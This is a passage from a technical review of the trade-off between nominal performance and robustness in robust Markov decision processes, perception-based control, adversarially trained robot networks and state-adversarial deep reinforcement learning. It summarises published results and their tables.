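Such caution is appropriate when the world can change that freely. Grand-Clément considers an adversary who may pick new transition probabilities at every step, after seeing the current state and action. Against a policy without memory, this adversary does exactly as much damage as one who chooses only once, from a set in which the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently.

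### Tracing the curve when only rewards are uncertain

Xu and Mannor wanted to avoid optimising for the worst case alone, which can produce a policy that is mediocre under every model. Write N(π) for the nominal return of a policy π and W(π) for its worst-case return over the allowed rewards. Their method maximises

λN(π) + (1 − λ)W(π)

for every weight λ from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary problem, and at λ = 0 it is the robust one. The designer doesn't have to choose a weight in advance, and can look at the whole curve before deciding.

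Xu and Mannor state that every policy on the curve maximises this sum for some λ. This is because the designer can mix two policies by tossing a coin before the first step to decide which one to follow. The mixture's nominal return is the average of the two policies' nominal returns. Its worst-case return is at least the average of their worst-case returns, because both policies face the same rewards, and the rewards that are worst for one may not be worst for the other. The curve therefore never bends inwards, so there is a straight line through each of its points that no available policy lies above. The slope of that line gives the λ for which that point maximises the sum.

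Conversely, for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, a policy that maximises the weighted sum must be on the curve, because any policy that did better on one measure and no worse on the other would have a higher sum. At λ = 0 or λ = 1, the sum ignores one of the measures, so a policy can maximise it even if another policy matches it on the counted measure and does better on the ignored one.

To find the policies, Xu and Mannor adapt backward induction. Let r̄ be the nominal reward and c(s) the best weighted sum obtainable from state s. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting,

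c(s) = max over q of { λ Σₐ q(a) r̄(s,a) + (1 − λ) min over r of Σₐ q(a) r(s,a) + Σₐ q(a) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) c(s′) }

This works because the transition probabilities p are known. The nominal and worst-case calculations use the same probability for each next state, so one number per state can represent both.

The remaining difficulty is the minimum inside the formula. Xu and Mannor assume that the uncertainty about rewards is separate for each state and is described by linear inequalities. The duality theorem of linear programming turns the adversary's minimisation into a maximisation over extra variables, and the designer can carry out both maximisations together. The result is a linear program (a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) in which λ appears only in the objective.

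A linear program always has a solution at a corner of the region that its constraints allow, and this region stays the same as λ changes. Parametric linear programming starts at the best corner for λ = 0, finds the value of λ at which a neighbouring corner becomes better, moves there, and repeats this until λ reaches 1. There are finitely many corners, so a finite list of solutions covers all values of λ. The number of moves can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but Xu and Mannor note that the method works well in practice. For discounted tasks without a fixed end, a single linear program covers all the states. Its main variables are the discounted frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state.

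The trade-off curve therefore consists of straight segments, unlike the smooth curve in linear control, where a little protection barely lowers nominal performance. In a Markov decision process, the nominal optimum is usually at a corner, and moving away from it lowers the nominal return at a fixed rate from the start. A designer who cares only slightly about the worst case may do best to keep the nominal policy.

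### The maintenance example

Xu and Mannor applied the method to a machine that wears out. At each stage, the operator either replaces the machine at a known cost or keeps running it, in which case it moves to the next level of wear with a known probability. The running cost and its uncertainty both rise with wear. At wear level h out of n, the cost can be up to 2h/n above or below its nominal value.

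Because the worst case is always the top of the range, maximising the weighted sum is the same as solving an ordinary maintenance problem in which running a machine at wear level h costs an extra (1 − λ)2h/n. The weight determines how much of the margin of error the operator budgets for. The extra cost is largest for worn machines, so a more cautious operator should replace them sooner.

The nominal policy has an expected (nominal) cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most robust policy raises the nominal cost by about 12%, to 18.76, and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12%, to 25.68. These points come from an exact calculation, so no policy with a nominal cost of 16.79 has a worst-case cost below 29.28.

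Xu and Mannor also tested each policy on 300 sets of running costs drawn uniformly from the allowed ranges. Policies close to the nominal one had the lowest average cost, but they did worse than the more robust ones when the score penalised large costs heavily. The nominal costs in this test were the true averages, so a risk-averse operator can benefit from robustness even when the model has no systematic error.

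### When the transitions are uncertain

Xu and Mannor's second example has five non-terminal states and four terminal states that give rewards. From state 1 the system goes to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability.

- **State 2** leads to state 4 in the nominal model, and from there to a reward of 10. In the worst case it leads to state 5.
- **State 3** always leads to state 5.
- **State 5** is the only state with a choice. The safe action earns 5. The risky action earns 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case.

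Suppose the designer gives the two measures equal weight. If the system reached state 5 through state 3, the risky action is better, because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. But if it came through state 2, the nominal model has already failed, because it gives the move from state 2 to state 5 zero probability. Only the worst case matters from then on, so the safe action is better. The best action in state 5 therefore depends on how the system got there.

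| Policy in state 5 | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 |
| Safe half the time, at random | 8.25 | 4.5 |
| Safe after state 2, risky after state 3 | 9 | 4.5 |

The last policy is better than "always risky" because it has the same nominal return and a higher worst case. It also has a higher nominal return than the random mixture, with the same worst case. The uncertainty set in this example is rectangular and convex, so a designer who cares only about the worst case can use backward induction without memory. The designer needs memory only when they want to do well on both measures.

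The general reason is that each history can have one probability under the nominal model and another under the worst-case model. A good policy should give more weight to the model under which the history so far is more likely. Backward induction keeps only one number per state, so it cannot store this information, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. Xu and Mannor concluded that the problem might be intractable. Grand-Clément supports this conclusion, reporting that it is NP-hard to maximise the average of a policy's returns under just two models with different transitions. This average is the weighted sum at λ = ½ when the uncertainty set contains a single alternative to the nominal model.

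Memory can matter much more than in this table. In the first section's three-state example, p is the chance that action 1 leads to the good state. If p can have any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1, no policy can guarantee more than 2.37, because every policy earns exactly that when p is ½. Flipping a coin at each visit guarantees 2.37, so memory cannot improve the guarantee.

But the policy from the first section, which tries action 1 once and switches permanently to action 2 if that fails, still has the highest possible nominal return. Its worst-case return is 2.34, which now occurs when p is about 0.44. Compared with the coin flip, its worst-case return is about 1% lower and its nominal return is twice as high. The best memoryless policy with the same worst-case return has a nominal return of only 2.39. An engineer who computed the curve only for memoryless policies would greatly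 overestimate how much nominal return a robust policy must give up.

### What each objective can find

Grand-Clément's notes from November 2026 also cover the case where a designer has a list of possible models and wants good returns in all of them. The trade-off curve then has one axis per model. The designer can maximise either a weighted average of the returns or the lowest of them.

Maximising a weighted average with positive weights always gives a policy on the curve. If the models differ only in their rewards, the designer can do this by averaging the rewards with the same weights and solving one ordinary Markov decision process. In this case, every point on the curve is optimal for some choice of positive weights, and can be reached by a policy without memory.

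If the transitions differ, suitable weights still exist for every point on the curve, although some may have to be zero. The policy may need memory, and finding it is NP-hard in general. If the search is restricted to memoryless policies, suitable weights are no longer guaranteed to exist for every point, because a memoryless policy cannot remember the result of a coin toss made before the first step to choose between policies.

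Maximising the lowest return recovers much less of the curve and may miss most of it. At least one of the solutions is on the curve, but others may not be. In the first section's example with a best guarantee of 1, the full curve is a straight line from returns of 1 and 2 under the two models to returns of ½ and 4. Maximising the lowest return finds only the first end, so it misses the policy that earns 4 under the second model, even if the designer thinks that model far more likely.

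Grand-Clément's proof also shows that a designer can always get a policy on the curve by choosing, among all the policies with the best guarantee, one with the highest total return across the models. Weighted averages have a smaller practical weakness, which is that they don't single out the intermediate points on the line. In this example, giving the first model more than four times the weight of the second produces one end of the line, and a lower ratio produces the other. At exactly four to one, every point on the line ties, so the designer has to construct intermediate points by mixing the policies at the two ends.

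### How the set changes the price

Since rectangular sets can be too cautious, Goyal and Grand-Clément, in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, proposed a set that links the states and is still solvable. They write each transition distribution as a blend of a few shared factors:

P(s′|s,a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s,a) wᵢ(s′)

Each factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states, and the fixed weights uᵢ(s,a) determine how much it contributes. In a medical model, a factor might reflect a genetic trait that affects a patient's progress at every stage of an illness. The adversary can change each factor separately, but a change to one factor alters the transitions out of every state that uses it.

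Backward induction still works if the adversary chooses each factor separately. In each round, the algorithm finds the worst version of each factor given the current state values, then the best action in each state given those factors. This doesn't contradict Grand-Clément's converse theorem, which requires a method to work for all rewards, including those that depend on the next state. In Goyal and Grand-Clément's model, rewards depend only on the current state and action. At least one optimal robust policy is deterministic, which makes it easier to explain and carry out than a randomised one.

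They compared the two kinds of set on a machine-replacement problem and on a model of drug dosage. The drug model has five health states and death, and a choice of low, medium or high doses. Lower doses earn more because they are less invasive. In the results below, each estimated probability (or each entry of a factor) can be wrong by up to 0.09. Scores are scaled so that the nominal policy earns 100 when the model is right.

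| Problem and uncertainty set | Worst case of nominal policy | Worst case of robust policy | Nominal score of robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, separate states | 85.46 | 86.62 | 97.81 |
| Machine, shared factors | 90.04 | 90.04 | 100.00 |
| Drug dosage, separate states | 31.51 | 38.69 | 89.56 |
| Drug dosage, shared factors | 35.63 | 36.56 | 92.92 |

In the machine problem, a designer who treats the states separately gives up 2.19 points of nominal score for 1.16 points of protection. With shared factors, the robust and nominal policies are the same, so there is no trade-off.

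The drug-dosage results are less favourable to the factor set. Its robust policy loses 7.08 points of nominal score and gains only 0.93 in the worst case. With separate states, the robust policy loses 10.44 points and gains 7.18, a much better trade-off. The nominal loss can also change abruptly with the size of the set. With shared factors, the robust policy lost and gained nothing when the allowed error was 0.05, but at 0.07 it already lost the full 7.08 points.

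Goyal and Grand-Clément conclude that the factor set is less conservative, and the nominal policy's worst-case scores support this. But in the drug-dosage problem, the best guarantee is lower against the factor set (36.56) than against the other set (38.69). If the factor set were just a smaller version of the other, its best guarantee would be at least as high. The two sets limit the total error in different ways, and neither is just a smaller version of the other, so the comparison mixes the effect of linking the states with the effect of the limits.

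Their stronger evidence comes from random errors. They drew 10,000 models in which the errors in different probabilities were independent and no larger than 0.09. In the drug-dosage problem, the policy designed for shared factors averaged 73.8 and the one designed for separate states averaged 64.9. For the machine, the averages were 97.6 and 95.8. The policies designed for separate states protected against combinations of errors that rarely occur by chance, and they performed worse in most other conditions.

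A designer who knows roughly how likely different errors are can use that information. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) describe the uncertainty by nested sets, each with a confidence level. An inner set might hold the true model with 50% confidence and an outer one with 95%. The chosen policy maximises expected return under the most damaging probability distribution that fits these levels. They show that this reduces to an ordinary robust problem with a single set, which is efficient to solve under mild conditions. The method accounts for how likely the extreme models are, but it optimises a different objective and doesn't trace the curve between nominal and worst-case return.

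Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) also used the factor model in *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*, which studied when to move patients from a general ward to intensive care before they deteriorate. They used records of almost 300,000 patients at 21 hospitals in Northern California. Under assumptions that they expect to hold in practice, both the nominal and the robust policy transfer every patient whose severity score is above a threshold, if there is a bed. The robust policy has a lower threshold, so it transfers more patients.

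A doctor can therefore see what the extra protection involves and what its drawback is. Earlier simulations had shown that transferring patients too aggressively fills the intensive care unit, which is associated with worse outcomes. Grand-Clément and colleagues found that treating the errors in different health states as unrelated could be overly conservative here too. Their results suggest that transferring only the patients with the highest scores could reduce deaths and shorten stays without filling many more beds, even in the worst case.

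## Learned perception: accuracy in training conditions against tolerance of error

When a robot steers by camera, a learned map, usually a neural network, estimates the robot's position from each image, and the controller acts on that estimate. Researchers call this perception-based control. The map's errors depend on the weather, the lighting and how closely the scene resembles the training images, so error measurements from one set of conditions may not hold in another.

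### Why the most accurate filter is the most sensitive

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, worked out how this mismatch affects the filter between the map and the controller. They assume that the map is right on average, so that its output is

yₜ = C xₜ + vₜ

Here x is the state, C selects what the camera can measure (a car's position, say, but not its speed) and v is random error with covariance R, which the designer estimates from the training data. The state follows xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + wₜ, where w is noise with covariance Q. The filter predicts the next state, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

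x̂ₜ₊₁ = A x̂ₜ + G(yₜ₊₁ − C A x̂ₜ)

The term in brackets is the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, and the gain G sets how far the estimate moves in response. If R is correct, the Kalman filter from the section on linear control uses the G that gives the lowest mean squared error.

Al Makdah and colleagues score each gain on nominal error, which is the mean squared error when R equals its estimate, and on sensitivity, which is the rate at which that error rises as R grows. A high gain corrects bad predictions quickly, but it also passes more of the map's error into the estimate. A filter with zero gain does not use the camera, so its sensitivity is zero and its nominal error is large.

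They prove that the lowest sensitivity a designer can get for a given nominal error falls strictly as the accepted error rises, from the Kalman filter to the filter that ignores the camera. For each positive λ, the proof finds the gain that minimises sensitivity plus λ times the error. This is the gain of a Kalman filter for a noisier camera, one with covariance R + I/λ instead of R. A designer can therefore make the filter more robust by treating the camera as noisier than it was in training.

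A system with one state shows the size of the effect. In this example, A is 0.9, and C, Q and R are all 1 until rain raises R to 4.

| Filter | Gain | Error in training conditions (R = 1) | Error in rain (R = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter for R = 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.83 |
| Kalman filter for R = 4 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.39 |
| Ignores the camera | 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

Designing the filter for rain raises its error in clear weather by 40% and lowers its error in rain by 24%. The more cautious filter is better once the noise variance has roughly doubled.

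Al Makdah and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated vehicle that had to follow a set path. They compared the Kalman filter with a robust filter whose gain suits a noise variance of about 3.4, although the nominal variance was 0.1. The vehicle followed the path more closely with the Kalman filter in nominal conditions and after small increases in noise, but did better with the robust filter when the variance rose to 2.5. Adjusting the controller as well as the filter didn't remove the trade-off.

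They also tested six filters on realistic errors from CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear and rainy weather. These errors didn't follow the bell curve that the theorem assumes. The filter that was most accurate in clear weather was again the most sensitive. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test measures sensitivity as the increase in error divided by the clear-weather error. If two filters' errors rise by the same amount in rain, the one that was more accurate in clear weather is rated more sensitive.

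The theorem applies only to filters with a fixed gain. A filter that detected the rain, for instance from unusually large differences between predicted and actual measurements, could switch between the first two gains in the table. Ignoring the delay in detection, its error would be 0.60 in clear weather and 1.39 in rain. Memory gave the same advantage in the first section's three-state example. A filter that can adapt may therefore avoid most of the trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity that is unavoidable with a fixed gain.

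### When an adversary chooses the errors

Al Makdah and colleagues measure the average effect of noisier images, and an attacker can do more damage than that. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, let an adversary see the true state and all the noise, then shift the whole record of measurements by a vector of length up to ε. The estimator is a matrix L that multiplies the record Y. The adversary raises its mean squared error by at least

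2ε E‖Lᵀ(x − LY)‖ + ε² λ_min

and by at most the same expression with λ_max in place of λ_min. Here E denotes an average over the noise, and λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of LᵀL. An estimator with large weights is therefore easier to attack, because it multiplies the adversary's shift as well as the signal.

Whether the best estimator needs large weights depends on observability, which engineers measure with the observability gramian, the counterpart of the controllability gramian:

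W = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + (A²)ᵀCᵀCA² + …

For a starting state x, xᵀWx is the sum of the squared measurements that x would produce without noise. If this sum is small, x barely affects the measurements, and the estimator has to amplify them to recover x. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower and an upper bound on the damage to the Kalman filter. The lower bound rises as the gramian W shrinks in every direction, and the upper bound falls as W's smallest eigenvalue grows.

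The simplest case is a single measurement y = cx + v, where x has variance 1 and v has variance 0.1. If c is 1, the best estimate multiplies y by 0.91. An adversary with ε = 0.5 then raises the error from 0.09 to 0.52. If c is ½, the best estimate multiplies y by 1.43, and the same adversary raises the error from 0.29 to 1.41. The damage is about 2.6 times as large because the sensor responds half as strongly. (The pattern reverses for very faint signals, since the best estimator then gives the measurement little weight.)

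These bounds describe how vulnerable the Kalman filter is, but not how much nominal accuracy a robust filter loses. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed whole trade-off curves for several systems. As observability fell, the curves moved towards higher errors and grew wider, as the curves for linear control did when controllability fell.

They also tested whether the trade-off came from using linear estimators. A small neural network, with two layers of ten units, had almost the same curves. Its true curves may be somewhat worse, because the attack on the network was an approximate search and may have missed the most damaging shifts. A larger network might do better, but there is little theoretical reason to expect this in a linear system, because linear estimators are already optimal there for both random noise and the worst-case disturbances of H-infinity control.

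Preparing the filter for an adversary also helped against an ordinary fault. When the sensor's readings drifted slowly up and down, the robust filter had a much lower error than the Kalman filter. It also did slightly better than a filter that combined the two classical approaches, even though Zhang and colleagues had tuned that filter for this test.

### When robustness is necessary for stability

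Both models leave out the fact that a learned map's errors usually grow as the system moves away from the training data. Errors can then build up through covariate shift, as in the first section's driving example. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition that prevents this.

Their argument needs four numbers:

- **R₀** is the largest error of the map on its training data.
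- **S** limits how fast the error grows with distance from the nearest training point. The limit must hold out to some radius r.
- **Φ** is the furthest that errors of size 1 can push the state under a given controller.
- **d₀** is the furthest that the system would stray from the training data if the map made no errors.

If the system is never further than d from the training data, the map's error is at most R₀ + Sd. Errors of that size can add at most Φ(R₀ + Sd) to the distance, so d ≤ d₀ + Φ(R₀ + Sd). If SΦ is less than 1, this rearranges to

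d ≤ (d₀ + ΦR₀)/(1 − SΦ)

The argument is complete if the right-hand side is at most r, because the system then never leaves the region where S applies. If S is 0.2, R₀ is 0.1 and d₀ is 0.5, a controller with Φ = 3 keeps the system within 2 units of the training data. With Φ = 4.5 the limit is 9.5, and with Φ = 5 there is no limit.

The condition on Φ acts as a robustness constraint on the controller. The designer minimizes nominal cost over the controllers that satisfy it, and this minimum can't be lower than the minimum without the constraint. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that robust control is notorious for being overly conservative, so they ask whether a looser constraint would be enough.

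For a class of systems in which a constant error pushes the state as far as any error of the same size can, Dean and colleagues constructed a map error that stops the controller with the lowest nominal cost from settling the system at its target. The slope of this error, S, equals 1/Φ for that controller. With this error, the system is stable if and only if the designer requires Φ to be strictly less than 1/S. In their example, the controller must bring an object's position and speed to zero. The error reduces both readings in proportion to the distance from the target, and the ordinary LQG controller fails.

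The proof shows that some error with slope S causes failure, but the error of a particular camera and network may be less harmful. The constraint is therefore necessary for a designer who knows only S. A designer who knew the actual shape of the error could sometimes use a less cautious controller with a lower nominal cost. Improving perception to reduce S also allows a larger Φ.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on synthetic images of a moving white circle and on dashboard images from CARLA. They estimated the circle's position with a linear map, and the car's with a convolutional network and with a system that matched visual features against about 200 reference images. Across 200 runs per case, the robust controllers stayed near the training data. Controllers that treated the position estimates as an ordinary noisy signal, including the LQG, drifted away from the training data until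 perception failed. The LQG had the lowest cost only under the assumption that errors don't depend on the state. Because that assumption was false here, the LQG was more fragile without performing better.

### Adversarial training on a robot

When a neural network chooses actions directly, designers can't calculate the trade-off and have to measure it. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured it on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognises gestures that switch the robot on and off. A second uses each set of 541 distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR) to choose one of seven movements.

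The researchers trained the gesture network adversarially, on images in which each colour value was changed by at most ε steps out of 255. For the LiDAR network they used a stricter method, which guarantees that the robot never drives forward when certain patterns of readings show an obstacle within 20 centimetres. Higher safety levels cover more patterns. They then tested every version in seven scenarios, such as following a person through a narrow hallway.

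| Network | Training | Accuracy on ordinary validation data | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture | Ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gesture | Adversarial, ε = 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gesture | Adversarial, ε = 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| LiDAR | Ordinary | 84.7% | Passed 7 of 7 scenarios |
| LiDAR | Safety level 1 | 76.8% | Passed 5 of 7 |
| LiDAR | Safety level 2 | 73.4% | Passed 4 of 7 |
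| LiDAR | Safety level 3 | 53.2% | Passed 0 of 7 |

The ordinary LiDAR network was the only one to pass every scenario, but an attack could make it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. The safer networks were immune to this, but the robot lost useful behaviour in exchange. At levels 1 and 2, these networks failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those where the guarantee forbids doing so.

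The gesture network's loss of accuracy looks more avoidable. At ε = 2, it classified only 32.5% of the altered training images correctly, about the same as random guessing among three classes. Its ordinary accuracy had fallen by 26 points, and it wasn't robust even on its training data. Lechner and colleagues had retrained only the last few layers of an existing network, so most of the network couldn't adapt to the attacks.

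The follow-up *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested 456 models to find out whether newer methods had improved the trade-off. The five methods were larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, a stronger penalty on large weights, and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The tasks were gesture recognition, LiDAR navigation and driving in a simulator built from real footage.

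The driving networks learned from summer and winter recordings. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 test runs in these seasons without leaving the road, but none could drive safely after training against the strongest attacks. The larger network and the vision transformer degraded less than the baseline. Adversarial training protects against tiny changes to pixels, but it also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which the training data didn't cover.

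In the gesture task, robustness was measured by attacking images with changes of up to 8 colour steps, and ordinary accuracy was measured on a new set of unaltered images. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on new, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, ε = 4 | 77.0% | 68.6% |
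| Small vision transformer | Ordinary | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| Large vision transformer | Ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, ε = 2 | 67.1% | 89.6% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, ε = 8, with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of nominal accuracy still outweighed the improvement by an order of magnitude. In the body of the paper, "improvement" means the few points that the newer methods recover, not all the robustness that adversarial training adds. For ResNet50, a standard image network, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 75 points and lowered nominal accuracy by 25. If the two sets of images are comparable, the training is worthwhile only when attackers alter more than about a quarter of the images. Few robots face attacks that often, so the paper's practical conclusion holds for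 this network.

This pattern doesn't hold for the last row of the table. Training a large transformer with weight perturbation raised its accuracy under attack from 20.8% to 89.7%. Its ordinary accuracy was also 3 points higher, though that difference is within the variation between runs. The ordinary version was therefore well below the trade-off curve. The robust version's ordinary accuracy is about 5 points below that of the most accurate network in the table. The size of the trade-off in 2021 thus depended heavily on the network and the training method.

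The LiDAR networks improved much less. At safety level 2, making the network sixteen times as large raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 78.5%, while ordinary training reached 85.2% at the larger size. The remaining gap to ordinary training was about three times the improvement at level 2 and about fifteen times at level 3. No network with a safety guarantee reached the 80% accuracy that earlier tests on the physical robot had suggested was necessary.

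### Training a robot policy to react less sharply

Since then, many robotics researchers have moved to vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, continue training such a model by reinforcement learning and add two penalties:

loss = ordinary loss + α · (sensitivity to the observation) + β · (change in the action since the last update)

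The sensitivity penalty is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the observation, capped at a maximum. The method computes it on the network's internal summary of the images, because computing it for every pixel would take too much memory. Like a lower gain in Al Makdah and colleagues' filter, the penalty makes the action change less when the input changes slightly. The other penalty stops the policy from changing abruptly between updates. One version, RobustVLA-C, also adjusts the training noise according to how often the robot succeeds.

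They tested the policies on simulated tasks with a robot arm. The best rival differs from row to row.

| Perturbation | RobustVLA | RobustVLA-C | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images, average of five kinds | 82.5% | 82.2% | 80.8% |
| Noisy actions, average of three levels | 54.8% | 54.7% | 53.5% |
| Rotated images and noisy actions together | 78.7% | 82.1% | 78.2% |

The gains are small. In the combined test, the version without the adjustable noise is half a percentage point ahead of the best rival, so the penalties alone explain little of the lead. Most of the gain from adjusting the noise comes from one of the four groups of tasks, where success rose from 68.2% to 82.0%. Some perturbations also remain difficult. When the image shifted sideways and upwards, RobustVLA succeeded 42.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for a rival.

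Zhang and colleagues report no success rates without perturbations, so it isn't clear whether RobustVLA does worse on clean inputs than the model it started from. The mildest tests suggest that any loss is small. When noise covered small blocks of the image, RobustVLA succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the original model. But a policy that was slightly worse on clean images could still do better on this test.

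### Repairing the image first

Another option is to repair the policy's input without changing the policy. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a repair network called ACO-MoE. For each image, a small router chooses one of several repair experts, which are parts of the network that learn different corrections. In simulation, the chosen expert restores the colours and marks the pixels that show the robot and the objects it needs, and the system replaces everything else with a plain background. The network learns from pairs of clean and damaged images, and the router receives no label for the type of damage.

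Fang and colleagues tested the system on eight simulated control tasks with seven kinds of damage: rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light and heavy compression. The kind of damage changed every five steps on average. These are natural degradations, so the test doesn't show how the system would perform under the deliberate attacks in Lechner and colleagues' work.

The policy came from DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that learns a model of its environment. Its average return was 769 on clean images and 562 on damaged ones. Repairing the images raised the return to 730, recovering 81% of the loss without changing the policy. The benefit varied widely between tasks. Repair raised the return from 13 to 699 in a task where a simulated cheetah runs, compared with 749 on clean images. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, it raised the return only from 483 to 489, compared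 with 543 on clean images. For six kinds of damage that the repair network was not trained on, the average return was between 70% and 97% of the return on clean images.

Marking the important pixels mattered more than restoring the colours. On a separate benchmark that replaces the background with moving video, removing the colour restoration reduced the return by about 11%, while removing the marking reduced it by 57%. The policy had trained on images without backgrounds, which partly explains its dependence on the marking.

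Hiding the background did not reduce performance on clean images. A policy trained and tested on clean images without backgrounds scored 769, and one given the full scene scored 767. A likely reason is that the system can treat each image differently. A filter with a fixed gain has to make the same compromise in sunshine and in rain, whereas a repair network can make large corrections to a blurred image and almost none to a clear one.

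Fang and colleagues also tested a version that repairs the full scene, using a real robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model with three billion parameters. The arm had to put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster. Across both tasks, motion blur reduced its successes to 3 out of 40 attempts, and repair raised them to 35. In a dimmed room with added noise, repair raised them from 0 to 33. Most other kinds of damage did not require repair. Even at full strength, rain, snow, haze, noise and compression increased the errors in the policy's predicted movements by at most 8%.

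On clean images, the arm succeeded in all 40 attempts both with and without repair. In a separate test, the repair changed the planned joint angles by only 0.015° on average. Forty successes are too few to rule out a small drop in the success rate, since a true failure rate of up to about 7% could plausibly produce the same result. Repairing the two camera images takes 1.3 milliseconds, about 1% of the time the policy needs to compute its next movements.

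## Deep reinforcement learning: must a robust agent score lower?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by acting, collecting rewards and adjusting the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Researchers often test its robustness on Atari video games, where the network receives the screen image and picks a joystick action. They also use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the network receives a robot's joint angles and speeds and sets the forces on its joints.

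An agent can play perfectly and still fail when its input changes slightly. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Huan Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested an ordinary agent that won every game of Pong 21 to 0. When an attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of its brightness range, the agent lost every game 21 to 0.

### An adversary that changes only the observation

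Huan Zhang and colleagues described this problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each true state s, an adversary picks an observation ν(s) from a set B(s) of allowed observations, and the policy chooses its action based on that observation. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state. In experiments, B(s) usually contains every observation in which no pixel or sensor reading is off by more than a budget ε.

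For a fixed policy, finding the strongest adversary is an ordinary decision problem, in which the adversary's actions are observations and its reward is the agent's loss. The agent's return against that adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over s′ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s′) Σₛ″ p(s″|s,a) [r(s,a,s″) + γ V(s″)]

Finding the best policy is harder because changing the agent's response to one observation affects every state in which the adversary can show that observation.

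An example with three states shows what can go wrong. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next state, and state 3 leads back to state 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. The first four rows below come from the paper, and the last follows from the same equations.

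| Policy | Attacked return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay nine times in ten | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Without an attack, the policy in the first row earns 100 from every state, which is the maximum. The adversary reduces this to 0 by always showing the policy a state that leads it to take the wrong action. The attack has no effect on the other four policies because their actions don't depend on the state they are shown.

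Under attack, no memoryless policy is best from every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent has to stay no matter what it sees, and then it earns nothing from state 1. Huan Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual definition of an optimal policy, one that is best from every state, probably doesn't suit this problem. A designer can still choose a policy by deciding how much each starting state matters.

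They left policies with memory to later work. In this example, memory would help a lot if the agent could see its rewards. It could stay once, move if that earned nothing, and stay from then on. This would earn 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two states, whatever the adversary showed it.

### Trading return against smoothness

Since an optimal policy may not exist, Huan Zhang and colleagues looked for a limit on the damage. They proved that an attack lowers the return by at most

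α × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy gives to any set of actions. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while no return can exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the attack changes the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

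Its main use was to suggest a training objective:

ordinary loss + κ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of [difference between the actions chosen at s and at ŝ]

The weight κ sets how much return the designer will risk for a smoother policy. A very large κ would push the agent towards acting the same way whatever it sees, like the last four policies in the table. The training program can search for the worst ŝ or calculate an upper limit on the difference. The second method can also prove that no attack within the budget would change a given action. It proved this for every action the agent took in Pong and for 47.5% of its actions in RoadRunner, a more complex game.

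The smoothness penalty worked much better than attacking the agent during training. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, attacking the agent on half of its training steps reduced its score without attacks from 3,168 to 174. On Humanoid, the penalty raised the score from 884 to 6,074 under attack and from 5,271 to 6,624 without attacks, so the ordinary Humanoid policy was below the trade-off curve.

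### The case that no trade-off is needed

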